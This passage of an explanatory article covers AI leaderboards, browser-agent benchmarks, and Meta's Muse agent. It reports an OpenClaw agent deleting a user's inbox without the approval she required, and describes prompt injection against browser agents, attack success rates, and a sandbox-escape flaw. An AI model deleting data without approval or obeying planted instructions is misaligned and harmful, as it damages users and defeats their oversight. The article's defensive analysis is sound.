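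Singh and colleagues also estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with freely downloadable weights had together received about 30 percent. In their experiments, training on such data raised a model's score on a related test by up to 112 percent. The team included researchers at Cohere, which competes with these companies, but that doesn't affect the calculations.

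The Arena's operators replied that any developer could submit private versions and that they had announced the policy publicly. They disputed the figures for open models and pointed out that the 112 percent came from a separate test judged by a language model. They also rejected the assumption that the versions were equally good, arguing that a developer who tries several and releases the one people like best has found a better model.

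They have a point, and new votes after the release will gradually correct a lucky score. But this works only if the public gets the version that earned the rating. In April 2025 Meta reached second place with an experimental Llama 4 model tuned for conversation. The version people could download ranked around 32nd when the Arena tested it. The operators said Meta should have made the difference clearer, and they tightened their rules.

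The dispute did little harm to the Arena's position. Its operators had turned it into a company, LMArena, and in January 2026 investors valued it at $1.7 billion. The company now sells evaluations to some of the developers it ranks, which is a conflict of interest that the university project didn't have.

### When a private comparison is better

For a particular job, a private comparison can still be more useful than a public ranking. A translator who works from Korean needs to know which model handles her documents, rather than which one most people prefer. The difference Friedman heard about between GPT-3 and GPT-4 could easily disappear in an average over everyone's prompts. She can also check each answer against a translation she trusts, whereas an Arena voter may be guessing. If the documents are confidential, she can compare models that run on her own computer.

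She can also test the settings and instructions she will actually use. Such playgrounds are now common. *Prototyping with AI models* describes a free one with adjustable settings from GitHub, the company Friedman used to run.

Most weaknesses of nat.dev's method are easy to reduce in a private trial. The translator can collect typical documents before she looks at any answers, write down what counts as a serious error, and have a colleague remove the models' names and shuffle the order. Thirty documents will usually be enough to reveal a model that leaves out paragraphs or invents names, and she will know what kind of mistake to look for afterwards. They won't show which of two nearly equal models is better, but then she can reasonably take the cheaper one.

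Friedman told Patel that the standard benchmarks existed only because nobody had yet deployed the models widely enough to learn what they were good at. He thought a better test would be the share of jobs on a site such as Upwork that GPT-4 could do by itself. In March 2023, he guessed that this share was extremely low.

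## Browser and personal agents since natbot: tests and first-hand reports

Friedman never measured natbot's success rate. Academic researchers started testing browser agents on large, fixed sets of tasks in 2023, when GPT-4 was the best model available.

### Success rates on fixed tasks

Shuyan Zhou and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University released *WebArena* in July 2023. They set up working copies of several kinds of website, including a shop, a discussion forum and a site for storing code, and wrote 812 tasks for them. Because the researchers ran the sites themselves, an agent could place orders or delete posts without affecting anyone. A program scored only the outcome, either by comparing the agent's answer to a question with the right one or by checking the site after an errand, for example to see whether an order existed. The best agent, built on GPT-4, completed 14 percent of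 the tasks, while computer science students completed 78 percent of a sample.

One way to improve on this was to train a model on browsing itself. Stanford HAI's *An Open-Source AI Agent for Doing Tasks on the Web* (2025) describes how Shikhar Murty and colleagues did this without human demonstrations. Their system, NNetNav, explored 20 websites by clicking and typing. At intervals, it used a language model to guess what user request could have led to those actions, and it dropped any run for which it found no sensible request. The researchers trained an agent on the roughly 10,000 runs that remained. The agent compared well with GPT-4 despite being smaller, but it completed only about one task in six. Murty said that such agents don't work very well on websites outside their training.

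Some developers reported success rates near 90 percent on WebVoyager, a set of tasks on live websites. Tianci Xue and colleagues, most of them at Ohio State University, questioned these figures in *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025). They found that an agent that did little more than search Google could complete 51 percent of WebVoyager's tasks. So they built Online-Mind2Web, a harder set of 300 tasks on 136 live websites, and had people judge every run.

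Browser Use, an open-source agent whose developers had reported 89 percent on WebVoyager, completed 30 percent of the new tasks. SeeAct, a simple agent that the same Ohio State group had released more than a year earlier, completed 31 percent. OpenAI's Operator did best, completing 61 percent. With 300 tasks, the margin of error on that figure is five to six percentage points either way, too small to account for Operator's lead over Browser Use.

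Scores then rose quickly. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4 in March 2026, it reported that the model scored 93 percent on Online-Mind2Web using only screenshots. The same model scored 67 percent on a corrected version of WebArena. These scores are far higher than natbot could have managed, and it is no longer accurate to say that browser agents don't work.

Scores this high depend more on the judge, though. Human judging is slow, so Xue and colleagues also built an automatic judge, which agreed with people about 85 percent of the time. That isn't accurate enough to reliably distinguish an agent that succeeds 93 percent of the time from one that succeeds 88 percent. The tests also leave out much of what makes an errand risky. WebVoyager, for instance, bars agents from logging in to prevent them from doing harm, but personal errands often require logging in and paying.

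### natbot's limits, four years on

Current browser agents no longer have most of natbot's specific weaknesses. Natbot's crawler reduced each page to a few thousand characters and could treat a drop-down menu as plain text. An agent that works from screenshots receives an image of the menu, and its model can return the position to click. Context windows have also grown from a few thousand tokens to hundreds of thousands, so an agent can keep earlier pages in the prompt and compare flights on different sites. Current agents can also work in several tabs, go back, ask the user a question and stop when they have finished.

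Meta trained the model behind its personal agent, Muse, specifically to use tools and follow instructions over long series of actions, according to *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026). GPT-3, which natbot used, had no such training. Meta's newer Muse Wonder models add what the company calls Active Memory, which carries details from one conversation to the next. *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Meta still acknowledges errors in multi-step reasoning.

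According to a summary in ClawBeat's *How I AI* (2026), a reviewer for Lenny's Newsletter tried Muse in September 2026 and liked the family schedules it produced, but it struggled to shop in a browser. This is only one review, so it can't establish a failure rate. LangChain's sample errand for natbot, buying a hat, was also a shopping task.

Developers have partly avoided the problem by having agents use the browser less. Muse connects directly to services such as email, so the model doesn't have to find the right button. It can pay with a one-time card number from Stripe's Link service, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). Neither feature helps when a shop blocks automated visitors, as Walmart's site did to one of natbot's first users.

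### How errors add up, and when they don't

In the earlier invented errand of ten independent steps, an agent that gets 90 percent of its steps right completes the errand 35 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, it completes the errand about 90 percent of the time, so a small improvement in a model can make a large difference to its user. It would need to get 99.9 percent of its steps right to complete 99 errands in 100.

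Real agents can notice some of their mistakes and undo them. If an agent gets a step right with probability *p*, and catches and repairs a fraction *r* of its errors, its effective success rate per step is

*p* + (1 − *p*)*r*

An agent that gets 90 percent of steps right on the first try and repairs half its errors therefore has an effective success rate of 95 percent per step, which raises its chance of completing the errand from 35 to 60 percent. If it repairs nine errors in ten, the chance is about 90 percent, the same as if it made a tenth as many mistakes and never repaired any.

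Some steps, such as paying or sending an email, can't be undone. Suppose an agent gets each of ten steps right 90 percent of the time and repairs nine in ten of its errors. Its chance of completing the task is about 90 percent. If the last step is a payment and the agent can't repair an error there, that chance falls to 82 percent. This is the reason to have a person approve the payment and let the agent do the other nine steps alone.

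The 35 percent figure also depends on the assumption that errors are independent. An agent could instead be perfect on nine websites out of ten and always get stuck on the tenth because it can't operate that site's calendar. It would still get 90 percent of steps right on average, but it would complete 90 percent of errands instead of 35. Three attempts would raise the chance of at least one success from 35 to 72 percent for an agent with independent errors, but wouldn't help this agent, which would fail on the same site every time. A second copy of the model, set to check the first, might well miss the same mistakes.

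Xue and colleagues' results suggest that the error rate per step isn't constant on real errands. Operator completed 83 percent of the tasks that took a person up to five steps, and 43 percent of those that took eleven or more. If 83 percent is the rate for five steps, a constant error rate would predict about 67 percent for eleven. The long tasks would have to average more than twenty steps to bring the prediction down to 43 percent. Probably the long tasks also contained harder steps, or an early misunderstanding ruined the later ones.

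### Prompt injection

The errors described so far were accidental, but an attacker can cause them deliberately by planting text that a model will follow as if it came from its user. Willison named this "prompt injection" in September 2022, less than three weeks before Friedman released natbot.

The weakness arises because the user's request, the developer's rules and the contents of a web page all reach the model as one sequence of tokens. Developers can label the parts and train the model to follow instructions from only some of them, but the model has to apply this distinction itself and sometimes fails. Ordinary software usually separates commands from data by a fixed rule.

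Browser agents are especially exposed to prompt injection because most of their work is reading text written by strangers. Anybody can write a product review or a forum post, and an agent looking for a hat may read dozens of them. An attack on a chatbot without tools mostly produces a bad answer. If the model can use the user's email account, the same attack could send private documents to a stranger. natbot had the same weakness, but an attacker had less to gain from it, at least in LangChain's copy, which didn't start out logged in to the user's accounts.

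When Anthropic began testing Claude as a browser agent in August 2025, its staff tried 123 attacks covering 29 scenarios. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time without special defences and 11.2 percent with them. By November, Anthropic had reduced the rate to about 1 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, against an attacker that combined several techniques, but it still wrote that no browser agent was immune.

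A 1 percent success rate is still a risk because an attacker can keep trying. If each of 100 malicious messages had an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one worked would be 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, and a service might notice the flood of messages. But an attacker can also learn from failures, and a malicious post on a popular page reaches many agents at once.

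Prompt injection was still a problem in 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* lists it among the areas needing improvement and describes the model, "like many peer models", as susceptible to it when working as an agent.

### Friedman's agent at home

Friedman had reached much the same view by using an agent every day. In January 2026 he installed OpenClaw, a free program by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. Briefly's *Meta acquired Moltbook, the AI agent social network that went viral* describes it as a wrapper that lets people talk to models such as Claude or ChatGPT through ordinary chat apps. It is a personal agent, meaning it runs continuously for one person and can use their accounts and devices. Friedman connected his to the cameras in his house and gave it his blood tests and DNA results.

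He told the rest of the story on stage at Stripe's conference on 30 April. The agent concluded that he was dehydrated, and he told it to do whatever it took to make him drink water. On 29 January it wrote that it could see him on the camera and that he should walk to the kitchen and drink a bottle while it watched. He did, and it sent him a picture of himself drinking, with the words "Good job." A few days later, while his Tesla was driving him home, the agent recommended a magnesium supplement for sleep and changed the car's destination to a Whole Foods on the way, and he bought the supplement.

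The stories show that an agent could already combine health records, live video, messages and a car's navigation without anyone writing a program for that particular errand. But Friedman chose them because they were crazy, and he didn't say how often the agent misread a camera or sent a pointless message, so we can't judge from them how often it worked correctly. He also wasn't sure which of his tests had suggested dehydration.

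A colleague, Meta safety director Summer Yue, had a worse experience in February, when an OpenClaw agent deleted her inbox, according to Gizmodo's *Meta Reportedly Building OpenClaw-Like Agent Called ‘Hatch’*. Yue wrote at the time that she had told it to suggest deletions and wait for her approval, which had worked on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the program had to condense the conversation to fit the context window, and her instruction to wait was lost. No attacker was involved. This is also a single case, but it shows that an agent with a much longer memory can still lose an important instruction.

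Friedman refused to connect his agent to any inbox that strangers can write to, because even the best models were still "trivially prompt injectable". He said he could use a well-crafted message to take over someone else's agent and have it send him their personal information or redirect their car. Keeping strangers' messages out removes the easiest method of attack, but an agent that browses the web is still exposed to instructions in pages that strangers wrote.

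Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, gives a slightly different impression in a translated interview, Huxiu's *Meta首席AI官Alexandr Wang披露Muse内幕* (2026). He recalls that Friedman trusted OpenClaw completely and was both excited and frightened by it. Wang himself was less careful about email. One of the first things he tried was a prompt Friedman had written for psychological self-analysis, and he let the agent use his emails and photos for it.

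### Start safe, or start capable

John Collison, Stripe's president, asked Friedman how a company could sell something this powerful to ordinary people. Friedman said a developer can either start with a perfectly safe product and slowly add abilities, or start with one that can do anything and slowly make it safer.

Starting safe lets the developer test each new ability before anyone depends on it, and limits the damage from a mistake to what the abilities released so far allow. Users also don't have to judge risks they can't assess. Collison objected that the result would be "lame and boring". A more serious version of the objection is that a developer who adds abilities one at a time has to guess which ones people want, and no developer would have predicted "watch me drink water".

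Developers who start with a capable agent quickly learn what people want, as Friedman did, and can also learn from realistic failures. Those failures harm early users and sometimes people who never agreed to take part, such as anyone whose private emails are in a user's inbox.

Friedman thought the market had "pretty much spoken" for the second approach, since everyone he knew ran coding agents with the permission checks turned off, but he admitted he didn't know the real numbers. His acquaintances are an unusual group. Programmers can also normally restore an earlier version of their code, so an agent's mistakes do them much less harm than they do to someone who has lost her email.

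Friedman compared adding safety to raising the reliability of a self-driving car from 90 percent to 99 and onwards. The comparison works for accidents, which become rarer as the product improves, but less well for attacks, because an attacker deliberately looks for the remaining 1 percent. "It's not safe right now," he said, and he called the agents "quite unsafe". He expected a race to release something equally powerful that was safe and reliable enough for people to like.

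### From OpenClaw to Muse

Meta was already competing to develop personal AI, an idea older than OpenClaw. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a 2025 memo, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised everyone an AI that would help them achieve their own goals. Wang said that he and Friedman helped write it. Unlike the memo, which described an aim, OpenClaw gave Meta's executives a working product to try.

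Friedman was probably the first person in Meta's AI division to use OpenClaw, according to the account Wang gave the podcaster David Senra in October 2026, which 龙 published in Chinese in *Alexandr Wang谈打造Muse*. Friedman got Wang interested, and for several weeks the two spent nearly every spare moment with their agents. Zuckerberg was trying OpenClaw too, and told the podcast Cheeky Pint (*Muse Wonder*, 2026) that it had coached him in mixed martial arts before Muse worked. In February, Wang and Friedman each wrote to Meta's board about personal agents, and a team built a prototype within a week or two.

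The prototype was occasionally magical but mostly broken. The team spent the next seven months making it reliable, working from a list of more than a hundred behaviours, each of which had to meet a set standard before release. At one check 80 might pass and 20 fail, which Wang didn't consider good enough. He thinks OpenClaw's popularity faded because it had wonderful moments but usually didn't work well. Wang was promoting a rival product, so he isn't neutral, but his judgement closely resembles what Friedman had learned from Copilot's first prototype. Wang also said that if one person's view shaped all of Muse, it was Friedman's.

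Muse came out in the United States on 8 September and had more than 2.5 million downloads in about two weeks, according to Witman (2026), in *A 44-minute call and a memo*. Users soon noticed that its configuration files had the same names as OpenClaw's, including SOUL.md, a plain text file that describes the agent's personality and the limits on its behaviour. Friedman replied that Meta had built Muse from scratch but that OpenClaw had "heavily inspired" it, and that Steinberger "got those things exactly right", according to ClawBeat's *Meta admits Muse's likeness to OpenClaw isn't a coincidence* (2026). Friedman added that he had bought several hundred Mac mini computers for his team after trying OpenClaw in January, according to Wallstreetcn's *上线12天跑赢ChatGPT，Meta爆款AI自曝老底，灵魂文件来自OpenClaw*.

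This makes OpenClaw's influence on Muse unusually well documented. Muse's connection with natbot is much weaker. Although Friedman worked on both programs, he and Wang trace Muse to OpenClaw. Both programs can open a browser and fill in forms for a user who has stated a goal, but almost every browser agent can do this.

Meta's safeguards deal with several of the dangers Friedman had described in April. Sheasha explains that each user's Muse runs on its own virtual machine, a walled-off computer in Meta's cloud. Inside it, another barrier separates the agent from the services that protect the user. The agent never receives real passwords, only substitutes, which a separate program called Sentinel replaces with the real ones as a request leaves the machine, according to eChai Ventures' *Founder Notes AI*. Sentinel also controls all outgoing traffic, and the agent can't override it. The user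 has to approve any email or purchase before Muse goes ahead. The approval request appears in the app, outside the conversation, so text on a web page can't imitate it there.

The design is meant to limit the damage when an attack fools the model. If hidden text on a hotel's page causes Muse to try to email the user's passport to a stranger, the user must still approve the message. The protection is weaker when the attack requires no forbidden action. Text that causes Muse to recommend a worse hotel could pass every check, and the user would approve the booking herself. Approval also works only if people read the requests, and someone who has accepted fifty sensible ones may not look closely at the next.

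Meta doesn't claim to have eliminated the risk. Sheasha writes that Muse "can and will still make mistakes", and Meta offers up to $130,000 to anyone who reports a successful prompt injection against a single user. *Meta Rushed to Fix Muse 'VM Escape' Vulnerability Immediately Before Launch* (Koebler, 2026) reports that Meta fixed a flaw in the isolation shortly before the launch that could have let a user out of the virtual machine and into sensitive company databases. For the Muse Wonder models, released in October, Meta still recommends that a person confirm any action that can't be undone.
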